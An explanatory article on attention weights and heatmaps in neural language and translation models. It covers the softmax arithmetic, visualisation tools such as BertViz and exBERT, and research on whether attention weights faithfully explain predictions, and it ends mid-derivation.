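# Attention heatmaps and whether attention weights explain predictions

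## What attention weights are and what a heatmap of them claims

An attention heatmap is a picture of the attention weights that a neural network computes while it processes an input. To update its representation of one position in the input, such as a word in a sentence, the network takes a weighted average of vectors from several positions. Attention weights are the weights in that average, and a heatmap shows each one as a shade between light and dark. The term also covers displays that draw the weights as lines of varying thickness between words or lay them over a photograph.

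Researchers at first used attention mostly alongside recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a translation model that uses attention instead of recurrence. BERT and the GPT series are transformers. The 2017 paper mentioned, as a side benefit, that attention might make models easier to interpret, and its appendix included pictures of the weights for a few example sentences. Since 2019 researchers have argued over whether such pictures explain a model's predictions.

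### From text to weights

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, usually common words or fragments of words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical fragments. The rows and columns of a transformer's heatmap therefore stand for tokens, and a rare word may take up several of them. The vocabulary also contains a few special tokens that are for the model's use and aren't part of the text. According to *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), BERT's input starts with a special token called CLS and ends with one called SEP. If the input contains two texts, SEP also separates them.

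The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector it learned during training. In the original transformer an embedding has 512 entries. Attention on its own ignores word order, so the model adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position.

From the vector at each position, an attention operation computes three more vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices. The query belongs to the position that the network is updating. Each position it can draw on has a key, which the operation compares with the query, and a value, which is the content that position contributes. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the query and the key entry by entry and add up the results. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with all queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, scaled dot-product attention is

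$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax function turns the scaled scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ for one query into attention weights that are all positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps the model train. Vectors with many dimensions tend to produce large dot products, and when the scores are large, the softmax gives almost all the weight to one position and responds very little to small changes. This leaves almost no gradient to learn from.

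### A worked row

Take the phrase "dull French film", and suppose the network is updating the position of "film". Let the dot products of its query with the three keys be 16, 8 and 0. With $d_k = 64$, as in the original transformer, the operation divides each by 8 and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (Without the division, "dull" would have received more than 0.999.) These three numbers make one row of the heatmap:

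| Position being updated | dull | French | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The cell under "dull" would be dark, the one under "French" pale, and the one under "film" nearly white. The complete heatmap for this phrase has three such rows, one for each query. (Phuong and Hutter write their matrices the other way round, so in their version each column holds the weights for one query.)

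The weights then multiply the value vectors. If the values for the three words are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is

$$0.67\,(1,0) + 0.24\,(0,1) + 0.09\,(1,1) = (0.76,\ 0.33)$$

Only the weighted sum of the value vectors goes on to the rest of the network. The heatmap shows the weights but not the value vectors they multiply, and a large weight on a very short vector adds little to the sum.

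Each row sums to 1, so a head has to place its attention somewhere. Adding 10 to every score in the example, giving 12, 11 and 10, leaves the weights unchanged, and so does subtracting 10. A row therefore shows how the positions compare with one another, but not whether the query matched any of them well. Trained transformers often put much of the weight on a token with little content relevant to the query, which is called an attention sink.

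The length of the input matters for the same reason. If all scores are equal, each token in a ten-token sentence gets a weight of 0.10, while each token in a 179-token film review gets less than 0.006. A shade that stands out in one heatmap may therefore be unremarkable in another.

### Encoders and decoders

In an encoder, every position can draw on every other position. BERT is an encoder, and the *BERT* paper (2018) presents this as an advantage over left-to-right language models, since each position can combine context from both sides. A decoder generates text one token at a time, and during training it must predict each token without access to that token or anything after it. A mask enforces this by replacing the scores of all later tokens with minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. GPT-2 is a decoder. Phuong and Hutter treat the mask as the main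 architectural difference between BERT and the GPT models.

The mask also changes the weights that remain. Suppose the query at "French" also has scores of 2, 1 and 0. In an encoder, its row is again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a decoder, the softmax covers only "dull" and "French", so the row becomes 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The row for "dull" has a single permitted cell, which gets a weight of 1 whatever its score. A decoder's heatmap is therefore a triangle, and the mask alone makes its first cell as dark as the scale allows.

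The original transformer combined the two kinds for translation. Its decoder also has cross-attention, in which the queries come from the translation produced so far and the keys and values come from the encoded source sentence. A heatmap of cross-attention has the source sentence along one axis and the translation along the other.

### Heads, layers and the parts without a heatmap

A head is one attention operation with its own learned matrices. The original transformer runs eight heads side by side, joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues argued that a single head would average information that several heads can keep separate. In their English-to-German test, a single-head version scored 24.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the eight-head version scored 25.8.

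A feed-forward layer follows the attention heads. It is a small network that processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, setting negative entries to zero and multiplying by a second matrix. It moves no information between positions, so it has no attention heatmap, but it can greatly change what a vector contains. The heads and the feed-forward layer together make up one transformer layer. The original encoder and decoder each have six of these layers.

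A residual connection runs around each of these parts and adds the part's input to its output. In the worked row above, the weight from "film" to itself is 0.09, but the residual connection also adds back the whole incoming vector for "film", which the heatmap doesn't show. The low weight therefore doesn't mean that the model has almost discarded the word.

### One attention layer or hundreds of heads

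The best-known experiments on attention as explanation used a much simpler kind of model than BERT. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector, a hidden state $h_t$, for each word. A single attention layer scores every hidden state against one query and applies the softmax. The hidden states themselves act as the values, and one final layer with parameters $\theta$ turns their weighted sum into a prediction:

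$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the result into probabilities. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to that paper, kept the same set-up. For a sentiment task, such a model has one row of weights per input, one step away from the output. But the recurrent network has already mixed neighbouring words into each hidden state, so a large weight on "waste" is a weight on a vector that sums up the surrounding text as well as the word.

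In a transformer, far more computation lies between most attention weights and the prediction than in a recurrent model. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, and *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) counts 384 attention patterns for every input. The smaller BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads. The IMDb film reviews that Jain and Wallace and the reply to their paper both used average 179 tokens. For a review of that length, BERT-base computes 144 matrices of 179 by 179, or about 4.6 million weights, while the recurrent model computes 179. Only the last layer's weights feed directly into the end of the network, and the vectors they combine are already mixtures built up by earlier layers. Anyone who wants to show "the attention" of a transformer must choose a layer, a head and a row, or a way of combining them. Jain and Wallace limited their main conclusion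 to recurrent encoders, so neither their result nor the reply settles whether attention weights explain a transformer's predictions.

### What readers conclude, and what would make it true

Jain and Wallace open with a heatmap of a hostile film review that includes the words "what a waste of time". The model's output is 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and "waste" is prominently shaded. They say it is tempting to conclude that this word is largely responsible for the prediction. More generally, a reader of a heatmap concludes that the darkest inputs caused the output. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) comes close to this view in describing the weights as a direct indication of which data are most important to the model, although it goes on to report the dispute and advises great care. Phuong and Hutter also describe the raw score as the degree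 to which a token is important for the prediction.

A weight of 0.67 means that the head multiplied one vector by 0.67. The reader of a heatmap draws a causal conclusion, which implies that the output would have been different without the word, or with much less weight on it. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. Wiegreffe and Pinter ask, in nearly these terms, whether high weights on certain inputs lead the model to its prediction.

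An averaged attention heatmap can look almost the same whether a model follows an instruction or breaks it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to use a particular word, and compares the times it complied with the times it used the word anyway. Where most of the failures occurred, the average weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model complied and 0.011 when it did not, and the average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in one particular head, but a reader with only the averaged heatmap could not have told success from failure. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal and warns against treating them as a direct measure of what information the model uses.

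In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who saw this heatmap would get better at judging when to trust the model, because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlighting is designed to have nothing to do with how the model decided.

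A heatmap can support the conclusion that the darkest inputs caused the output only if it is a faithful explanation, and plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness. The "waste" heatmap looks right because a person asked to justify a negative verdict would have picked the same word, but this doesn't show that the model relied on it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. They also warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, for instance when a judge relies on one to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether a person wants a faithful explanation or only a reasonable rationale for the prediction, which is a lower standard.

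Testing whether a heatmap is faithful requires intervening on the model. The usual method, erasure, removes the inputs that the heatmap marks as most relevant to see whether the prediction changes, or the least relevant to see whether it stays the same. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) consider most earlier definitions of faithfulness too informal and replace them with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation's scores to predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires the intervention to put the model in a kind of state that its training covered. They designed their own model to meet these conditions, but the conditions are also useful for judging attention. Attention weights come with no prediction of how much an intervention would change the output, so the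 tester has to supply one, typically that larger weights should go with larger changes. Deleting a word or swapping in different weights can also put the model in a state it never met in training, and then a change in its output may reveal little about the original prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will pass such tests on every input, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so must leave something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. On that view, attention might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

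## How BertViz, exBERT and other viewers draw attention

Viewers are programs that draw a transformer's attention weights. Their designers choose which weights to show, how dark to draw them and whether to combine heads, so the same weights can look quite different in two viewers.

### Jones's viewer and the head view

In 2017 Llion Jones, who co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote a viewer for Tensor2Tensor, Google's open-source library for training neural networks. It prints the text in two columns and draws lines between tokens on the left and tokens on the right. Each head has its own colour, and the viewer overlays the lines of all the heads in a layer.

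The script *babi_attention.js*, which appears to be adapted from Jones's code, sets each line's opacity to its attention weight divided by the number of heads switched on. With eight heads on, a weight of 0.8 in one head produces a barely visible line with an opacity of 0.1. Hovering over a token redraws its lines without the division, which raises that line's opacity to 0.8. Clicking a coloured box switches a head on or off, and double-clicking isolates it. A faint line in the initial view can therefore represent either a small weight or a large weight in one of many heads.

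In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, Vig (2019) extended this viewer, which Jones had written for encoder-decoder models, into the tool now called BertViz. Vig adapted it to BERT and GPT-2 and added two more views.

BertViz uses Jones's design for its head view, which takes a text's tokens and attention weights as input. Lines connect the query tokens on the left to the tokens they attend to on the right, and a heavier line means a larger weight. The user chooses a layer and one or more heads, and can select a single token to see only its lines. For BERT, which accepts two sentences at once, a filter can show only the lines from one sentence to the other.

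Some heads have patterns that are easy to recognise in this view. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows that head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 gives most of its weight to the previous token. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig found other GPT-2 heads that link the items of a list or link an acronym to the words it stands for. He noted that similar patterns appeared for other inputs, but judged them by eye and didn't count how often they held.

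In one use case, Vig examined gender bias by giving GPT-2 two prompts that differed only in the last word. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the model continued with "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about.'", which implies that "She" is the nurse. When the prompt ended in "He", it continued with "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which implies that "He" is the doctor. Vig then found a head that seems to connect pronouns with the people they refer to, in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor".

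The two continuations are evidence of bias even without the head view, which adds a candidate for where in the model the bias arises, one head out of 144. Vig proposed that this could help people control the bias, but he didn't test whether changing the head's weights changed the continuations, so the example doesn't establish that this head is responsible. *Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models* (2021) later used BertViz to draw BERT's attention between an occupation such as "nurse" and the rest of a sentence, and also extracted the weights between the occupation and gendered words to analyse them numerically.

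### The model view and the neuron view

The model view uses the same data as the head view but draws every head at once, in a grid with one row per layer and one column per head. Each cell is a thumbnail of that head's lines. The thumbnails show only the overall shape of the pattern, and the user clicks on one to enlarge it and read the tokens.

Vig suggested using the grid to find heads that are relevant to a task. To decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, for example, it may help to know which words the model links across them. Heads that make such links have cross-hatched thumbnails because their lines run from each sentence to the other. Vig picked out head 0 in layer 3 of BERT this way. The grid for GPT-2 showed many heads whose lines all converge on the first token. Vig took this to be a null pattern, which a head produces when the text lacks what the head responds to.

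The neuron view goes one step further back, to the query and key vectors. The user selects a token, and the view sets out the calculation of its weights in columns:

- the query vector of the selected token, which has 64 entries in BERT-base and GPT-2 small
- the key vector of each token that the query can draw on
- the entry-by-entry products of the query with each key
- the sum of those products, which is the dot product
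- the weight after scaling and the softmax

Positive entries are blue and negative ones are orange, with stronger colour for larger values. In the "dull French film" example, the dot product of "film" with "dull" was 16. The neuron view would show the 64 products that add up to 16, so the reader could see which vector entries contributed most.

Vig used BertViz's neuron view on head 10 in layer 1 of GPT-2, whose weights shrink steadily as tokens get further from the query. The query vectors were almost identical for every token except the first, so the weights could hardly depend on which token was the query. A few of the 64 entries in these vectors seemed to account for the decline. Vig suggested changing those entries to control how quickly attention fades, perhaps making it fade more slowly for a scientific text than for a children's story, but he didn't try it. None of BertViz's three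 views shows the value vectors, which Vig listed as future work.

### exBERT

Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020) built *exBERT* partly in response to the warning that attention weights alone can mislead. The viewer draws the weights and also searches other text for vectors similar to those at each position, to show what they have in common.

exBERT's drawing resembles BertViz's head view. It prints the tokens in two vertical columns and joins them with curves. Two small blue matrices beside the columns break the attention down by head, one for the attention leaving each token and one for the attention arriving at it. The user chooses a layer and any set of heads, and the curves show their combined weights. Hovering over a token hides the other tokens' curves and shows the model's top predictions for that position, or for the next token in a model such as GPT-2.

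With BERT and similar models, the user can also replace a token with a special mask token, which carries no information about the original word, and rerun the model to see how the attention and predictions change. This simple form of erasure tests the influence of a word rather than an attention weight.

exBERT has a separate switch that hides the special tokens CLS and SEP, which often receive most of the attention. It then rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, which makes weaker patterns between ordinary words easier to see.

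exBERT's search needs an annotated collection of text, such as *The Wizard of Oz* with each word's part of speech, grammatical role and entity type. The model processes the collection in advance, and exBERT stores the vectors from every layer. When the user selects a token, exBERT finds the 50 stored tokens whose vectors are closest in direction to its own. It shows each one in its sentence and draws histograms of their labels. The user can also search by head, in which case exBERT compares the outputs of the chosen heads, and the histograms include the labels of the words that received the most attention.

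Hoover and colleagues masked "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searched a collection of text for the nearest matches to the masked position. In the first layers, the matches were mostly punctuation and words like "the", the most common tokens in English. By layer 9 they were verbs, so the model had encoded what kind of word was missing. Searching with the outputs of the heads found verbs in considerably earlier layers. In one layer 5 head, the masked position attended to "to", and its matches were verbs that attended mainly to an auxiliary.

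The 2019 preprint by Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann reports a pattern that a user who checks heads one at a time would miss. In layer 5, 18 of the 50 matches had most of their attention on the direct object of a verb, but no single head showed this pattern. A combination of two heads reproduced it, though the pair sometimes picked out words like "the" instead.

Fifty neighbours are still a small sample, and because exBERT chooses them for their similarity to one token, they can't show what a head does with dissimilar text. Hoover and colleagues accept this and recommend using the tool to form hypotheses that researchers then test statistically on a larger scale.

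Hoover and colleagues also used exBERT to study gender bias in GPT-2, and the result fits poorly with the idea that an attention picture explains the prediction. After "The man visited the nurse and told", GPT-2 gave "her" a probability of 90% as the next word and "him" 6%. When "doctor" replaced "nurse", "him" rose to 68% and "her" fell to 18%. The attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same for both sentences when compared by eye. The patterns in earlier layers may have differed, but someone who looked only at the last three could not have seen that the prediction had reversed. In Vig's example, by contrast, one head's weights did change when he changed the pronoun.

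### Lines, cells and shades

A line shows directly which two words a weight connects. But a head has as many weights as the square of the number of tokens, so a sentence of 50 tokens needs 2,500 lines, and strong lines cover weak ones. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose lines for sentences in *AttentionViz*, a tool for studying many inputs together, because they expected lines to be easier to read than heatmaps. When they drew every weight for an image, the result was often too crowded to interpret.

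A matrix gives each weight its own cell, so the weights don't overlap. A head that attends to the previous token appears as a diagonal stripe, which is recognisable even when the matrix is small. But the reader has to trace a cell to both margins to find its two words, and this gets harder as the text grows. Hoover and colleagues print the tokens twice because the weight from one word to another usually differs from the weight in the other direction, and a single column would mix the two. *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) lists further designs, including radial layouts and scatterplots.

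A viewer can reduce clutter by drawing only the largest weights. AttentionViz can draw the two largest for each token, and one of its image displays draws only weights above 0.1. Each row sums to 1, so that display draws at most nine weights per row. In a vision transformer that divides an image into 49 patches and adds a CLS token, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each position 0.02, so the display draws nothing for it. If the viewer instead draws two lines per token, a head with nearly equal weights everywhere still gets two lines and can look selective.

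Averaging heads can produce a pattern that no individual head has. In the table below, head A mostly attends to the previous word and head B to the next word. Each triple gives the weights on "dull", "French" and "film", in that order.

| Position being updated | Head A | Head B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 |
| French | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.45, 0.1, 0.45 |
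| film | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 |

In the average, every word appears to divide its attention equally between two words. Neither head does this, and the average doesn't show which head attends in which direction. Some averaging is hard to avoid in large models. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) describes a viewer for a video generation model that first shows the average over every head and layer at each generation step. The user can then view a single head or the average of one layer.

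On a fixed colour scale from white at 0 to black at 1, the darkest cells of the average are mid-grey, visibly paler than those of head A, which gives the reader a little warning. General plotting software often removes that warning by stretching the scale to fit each matrix, with the smallest value white and the largest black. A weight of 0.45 in the average then looks as dark as 0.8 in head A, and a nearly even row of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 can come out as black, light grey and white. If the heatmap is printed without a colour scale, the reader cannot tell these cases apart.

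Hiding special tokens changes the displayed weights as well as the colours. Suppose a BERT head gives 0.05 to CLS, 0.04 to "dull", 0.02 to "French", 0.01 to "film" and 0.88 to SEP. If the viewer hides CLS and SEP and rescales the rest, the three words get 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The head put only 7% of its attention on these words, but it now seems to have a clear preference among them. exBERT and AttentionViz both rescale this way. Rescaling does show relative preferences, and the user can turn it off, but a screenshot doesn't show that it was on.

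### Millions of weights

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each of its 144 heads computes a matrix of a million weights, or 144 million in total. The causal mask sets almost half of them to zero. At one pixel per weight, all 144 million would fill about 69 high-definition screens. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take 576 megabytes, and doubling the length of the text quadruples this. A model with 1,000 heads and a text of 100,000 tokens would produce ten trillion weights, or 40 terabytes.

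A model doesn't need to store its attention weights to produce its output, because the next step uses only the weighted sum of the value vectors. The programs that run attention on graphics processors, called kernels, can therefore discard each weight after using it. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, works through the attention matrix in small blocks and keeps running totals.

The row for "film" from the earlier example shows how this works. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The program multiplies each value vector by the exponential of its score and adds it to a running vector, while a second total collects the exponentials:

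| After reading | Running vector | Sum of exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| dull | (7.39, 0) | 7.39 |
| French | (7.39, 2.72) | 10.11 |
| film | (8.39, 3.72) | 11.11 |

Dividing the last vector by 11.11 gives (0.76, 0.33), the same output as before. The program never calculated the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because it divided only once, at the end. (Real kernels also track the largest score so that the exponentials don't become too large to represent.) Not calculating the weights saves memory and avoids moving large matrices between the processor's fast and slow memory, which often limits the speed.

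A viewer therefore needs weights that the fast kernel would not produce. The *BertViz* documentation tells users to turn on the output_attentions option when they load a model, which makes the software return the full matrices. This slower calculation performs the same arithmetic, apart from rounding, so the viewer still shows the right weights. But it again has to store the full matrices, which may not fit in the processor's memory for a long text. Researchers can instead save the queries and keys and recompute the weights of one head or one row.

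### Viewers for many inputs

BertViz draws one input at a time, so a user who wants to know what a head generally does has to inspect and remember many pictures. AttentionViz draws one head's behaviour on about 200 sentences in one scatterplot. Each token appears twice, once as a query and once as a key, and the layout is designed to place a query close to the keys that get large weights from it. AttentionViz reduces the 64-dimensional vectors to two or three dimensions with a method such as t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together.

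In a plot that shows queries and keys together, distance doesn't automatically correspond to attention, which depends on dot products. Yeh and colleagues used two adjustments that leave every attention weight unchanged. They added one fixed vector $v$ to all the keys of a head, which changes every score for a query $q$ by the same amount, $q \cdot v$, so the softmax output stays the same. They also multiplied the queries by a number $c$ and divided the keys by it, which leaves each dot product the same. With the right $v$ and $c$, the clouds of queries and keys overlap. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, the rank correlation between distance and dot product was then −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always had larger dot products.

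Those correlations describe the vectors before the reduction to two dimensions, which distorts distances further. One researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed asked how to know whether to trust the shapes. The tool's grid of all 144 heads did reveal patterns, such as spirals for heads that attend to the next token, and Yeh and colleagues confirmed these patterns in the ordinary single-sentence view. Preparing each set of sentences took about three hours on a high-end GPU. AttentionViz also leaves out the value vectors.

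In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the human viewer with a vision transformer. They collected the attention matrices that language models produced while completing Java code, treated them as images, and trained the transformer to fill in hidden parts. It did so efficiently, which suggests that the matrices contain regularities a program can learn, but recognising a pattern doesn't explain its effect on the output.

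Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) starts with a scatterplot in which each point is an attention head, placed according to measures such as how often it continues a repeated sequence. The user picks a head and sees its attention on texts from a large dataset, with each token shaded by the largest weight it gives to any other token. For any pair of tokens, the tool can also calculate which features contributed to the attention score and what the head then passed on. A feature is a pattern that a separate network has learned to detect in the model's internal vectors, such as "the current token is 1".

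The wider dataset revealed two more behaviours in a Claude Haiku 3.5 head that earlier work had studied for its role in measuring the length of a line of text. The head linked the pieces of words that the tokenizer had split, and it linked the two pieces of years between 1000 and 1999, so that "776" attended to the "1" before it. Varying the year in a fixed sentence showed that the attention was strong only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature calculations had revealed.

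In another case the tokens themselves were misleading. A head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in the phrase "a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the position of that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries in place of "Ivory Coast", the median weight was 0.27. The head appears to respond to a country that doesn't match the one under discussion, which a reader couldn't tell from a heatmap labelled only with words.

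Luger and colleagues evaluated their own tool on four heads and say they only partly understand one. The public version includes the interface and demonstrations for Gemma 3 1B and some heads of Haiku 3.5. Users can't type in a new sentence, and they have to build the server themselves if they want live feature calculations.

### BertViz and exBERT today

BertViz is still available as a Python package, now at version 1.4.1. The head and model views work with most models from the Hugging Face library and with other transformers whose weights come in the same format. The neuron view works only with modified copies of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, because it needs queries and keys that the library doesn't return. The documentation describes BertViz as a tool for shorter inputs and suggests loading only some layers when the text or model is large.

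exBERT has aged more. The repository that Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann maintain is at version 0.9 and has no formal releases. Its instructions for adding a model follow version 2.8 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, from 2020. It handles one sequence at a time and supports only English, and preparing a text collection for the search can take many gigabytes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, still presents BertViz and exBERT as tools for interpreting encoders such as BERT, while cautioning against treating attention weights as faithful explanations.

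The BertViz documentation has a similar caution under the heading "Attention as 'explanation'?". It states that drawing the weights doesn't necessarily explain predictions directly, and refers users who want to know how the input influenced the output to saliency methods, which estimate each input token's effect on the prediction.

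## Why attention displays looked like explanations

Attention began in machine translation, a task that suited heatmaps. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one vector, and their quality fell on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) let the decoder compute a new weighted average of the source positions for every word it produced. This raised the BLEU score on an English-to-French test from 17.82 to 26.75. Bahdanau and his colleagues described each weight both as the probability that the new word translates a given source word and as the importance of that source position in generating the new word. The first description concerns word alignment, the matching of words in a sentence to words in its translation, while the second is much closer to an explanation of the output.

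### Alignment in translation

Bahdanau and colleagues printed four heatmaps. They chose one sentence arbitrarily and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, so they didn't simply pick the best-looking examples. In one, the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", which reverses the word order. The weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the weight for "économique" on "Economic", and the weight for "européenne" on "European". Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that the alignments "agree well with our intuition", but they didn't measure the agreement.

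Bahdanau and colleagues also approved of a case where the weights departed from conventional alignment. When the model translated "the man" as "l'homme", it gave weight to both "the" and "man" in producing "l'", which a conventional alignment would link to "the" alone. They argued that the model's version was better because the French article depends on the noun that follows. That argument is sensible, but a heatmap judged by eye can hardly fail if both matches and departures count in the model's favor.

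Translation is a favourable case for attention heatmaps because most words in a translation have a counterpart in the source, which anyone who reads both languages can identify without knowing anything about the model. Each output word has its own row of weights, so a 20-word translation allows 20 checks. A sentiment classifier of the kind Jain and Wallace studied has one row for a whole review, and there is no agreed answer for what that row should contain. The translation decoder also gets almost all its information about the source through attention (the only other route in Bahdanau's model is the decoder's starting state), so badly misplaced weights ought to hurt the translation.

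*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compared attention weights with word alignments that people had made by hand for 508 German-English sentence pairs. It treated the source word with the largest weight as the model's alignment. The alignment error rate, where 0 is perfect agreement, was 0.37 for the better of two models and 0.60 for the simpler one. GIZA++, an older program built for alignment, scored 0.31. In the better model, 54% of the total weight fell on the hand-aligned words. The share was 68% when the model produced a noun and 49% when it produced a verb.

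The model nevertheless predicted verbs more accurately than nouns on average. Much of the remaining weight for verbs went to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects, which can all affect the choice or form of a verb. Ghader and Monz concluded that this attention is useful and that forcing it onto the aligned word would lose information. They didn't change the weights, so their evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a good alignment may differ from a good account of what the model used.

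Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found a much larger mismatch. They checked how often the most heavily weighted source word was the one chosen by fast-align, another alignment program. The two agreed for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five language directions, but for only 14.9% from German to English. In their German-English example, all the weights were off by one position, although the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation for this. The encoder was recurrent, so a weight on a neighboring word could still have brought in the right content. Ghader and Monz's model translated from German to English without such a breakdown, so the language pair alone can't be the cause.

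A reader of that heatmap would have picked the wrong word nearly every time, and the quality of the translation would not have revealed the mistake. The opposite mismatch may also occur. The tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) cites a paper by Ferrando and Costa-jussà whose title states that attention weights in transformer translation models fail to align words but largely explain the predictions.

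### Regions of a photograph

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to image captions. A convolutional network turned each photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors. A recurrent decoder then wrote the caption, computing a new weight for each of the 196 grid positions at every word. When Xu and colleagues displayed the weights as brightness over the photograph, the bright area often covered the object that the current word named. They wrote that the alignments "correspond very strongly with human intuition" and that the pictures added an "extra layer of interpretability".

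Xu and colleagues measured the quality of the captions. On the COCO collection of photographs, for example, the model scored 23.90 on METEOR, another measure of agreement with human-written text, against 20.71 for the best earlier system. Their evidence about the maps consisted of example images. Some of these had mistaken captions, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand", and they suggested that the maps give an intuition of why the model erred. They didn't test these explanations, for instance by covering the bright region and generating the caption again.

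These maps are convincing partly because of how Xu and colleagues made them. They enlarged the 14 by 14 grid sixteenfold and blurred it, which turned coarse squares into smooth bright areas. The vector at each grid position also draws on an area of the photograph larger than its square, so the model used information from beyond the edge of the bright area. During training, a penalty pushed the weights on each position to add up to about 1 over the whole caption, which encouraged the bright area to move around the image as the caption proceeded.

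In image captioning, a reader can roughly check a heatmap against the photograph by seeing whether the highlighted area for "dog" is on the dog. A fair test would count how often the highlight matches the named object over many random photographs and compare the result with a trivial rule, such as always highlighting the centre, where photographers often put their subject. This check doesn't work for words like "of" and "with", which have no matching region.

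### Weights that add up to 1

The weights also had a practical appeal. They are part of the calculation that produces the output, so nobody has to build a second model to approximate the first. For the recurrent models of the time they cost nothing extra. Erasure, by contrast, needs a new run for every word removed, or 179 runs for an average IMDb review. (The fast kernels used for large transformers have since taken away some of this convenience.)

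As examples of this view, Jain and Wallace quote Li and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and list five other papers from 2015 to 2017, including *Show, Attend and Tell*, that claim interpretability for attention. They add in a footnote that one of the two had made such a claim himself in 2016. In another footnote, they give their impression that work on translation doesn't usually emphasise interpretability. If so, many of the claims came from tasks without the hand-made alignments that let Ghader and Monz check the weights.

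In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) write that researchers used attention to interpret decisions because it gives a distribution over the inputs. They cite papers that used the weights to explain or debug a system's decisions, and others that used them to pick out important traits of a dataset. They also note that a heatmap implies a ranking of the inputs by importance. *What Does BERT Look At?* had a different aim but also called attention "naturally interpretable" because each weight has a clear meaning.

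The weights are indeed shares of the weighted average, but reading them as shares of responsibility for a prediction goes wrong even in the simple recurrent classifier, where the weights are one layer from the output. Before the final function $\sigma$ converts it into a probability, the classifier's score can be written as

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

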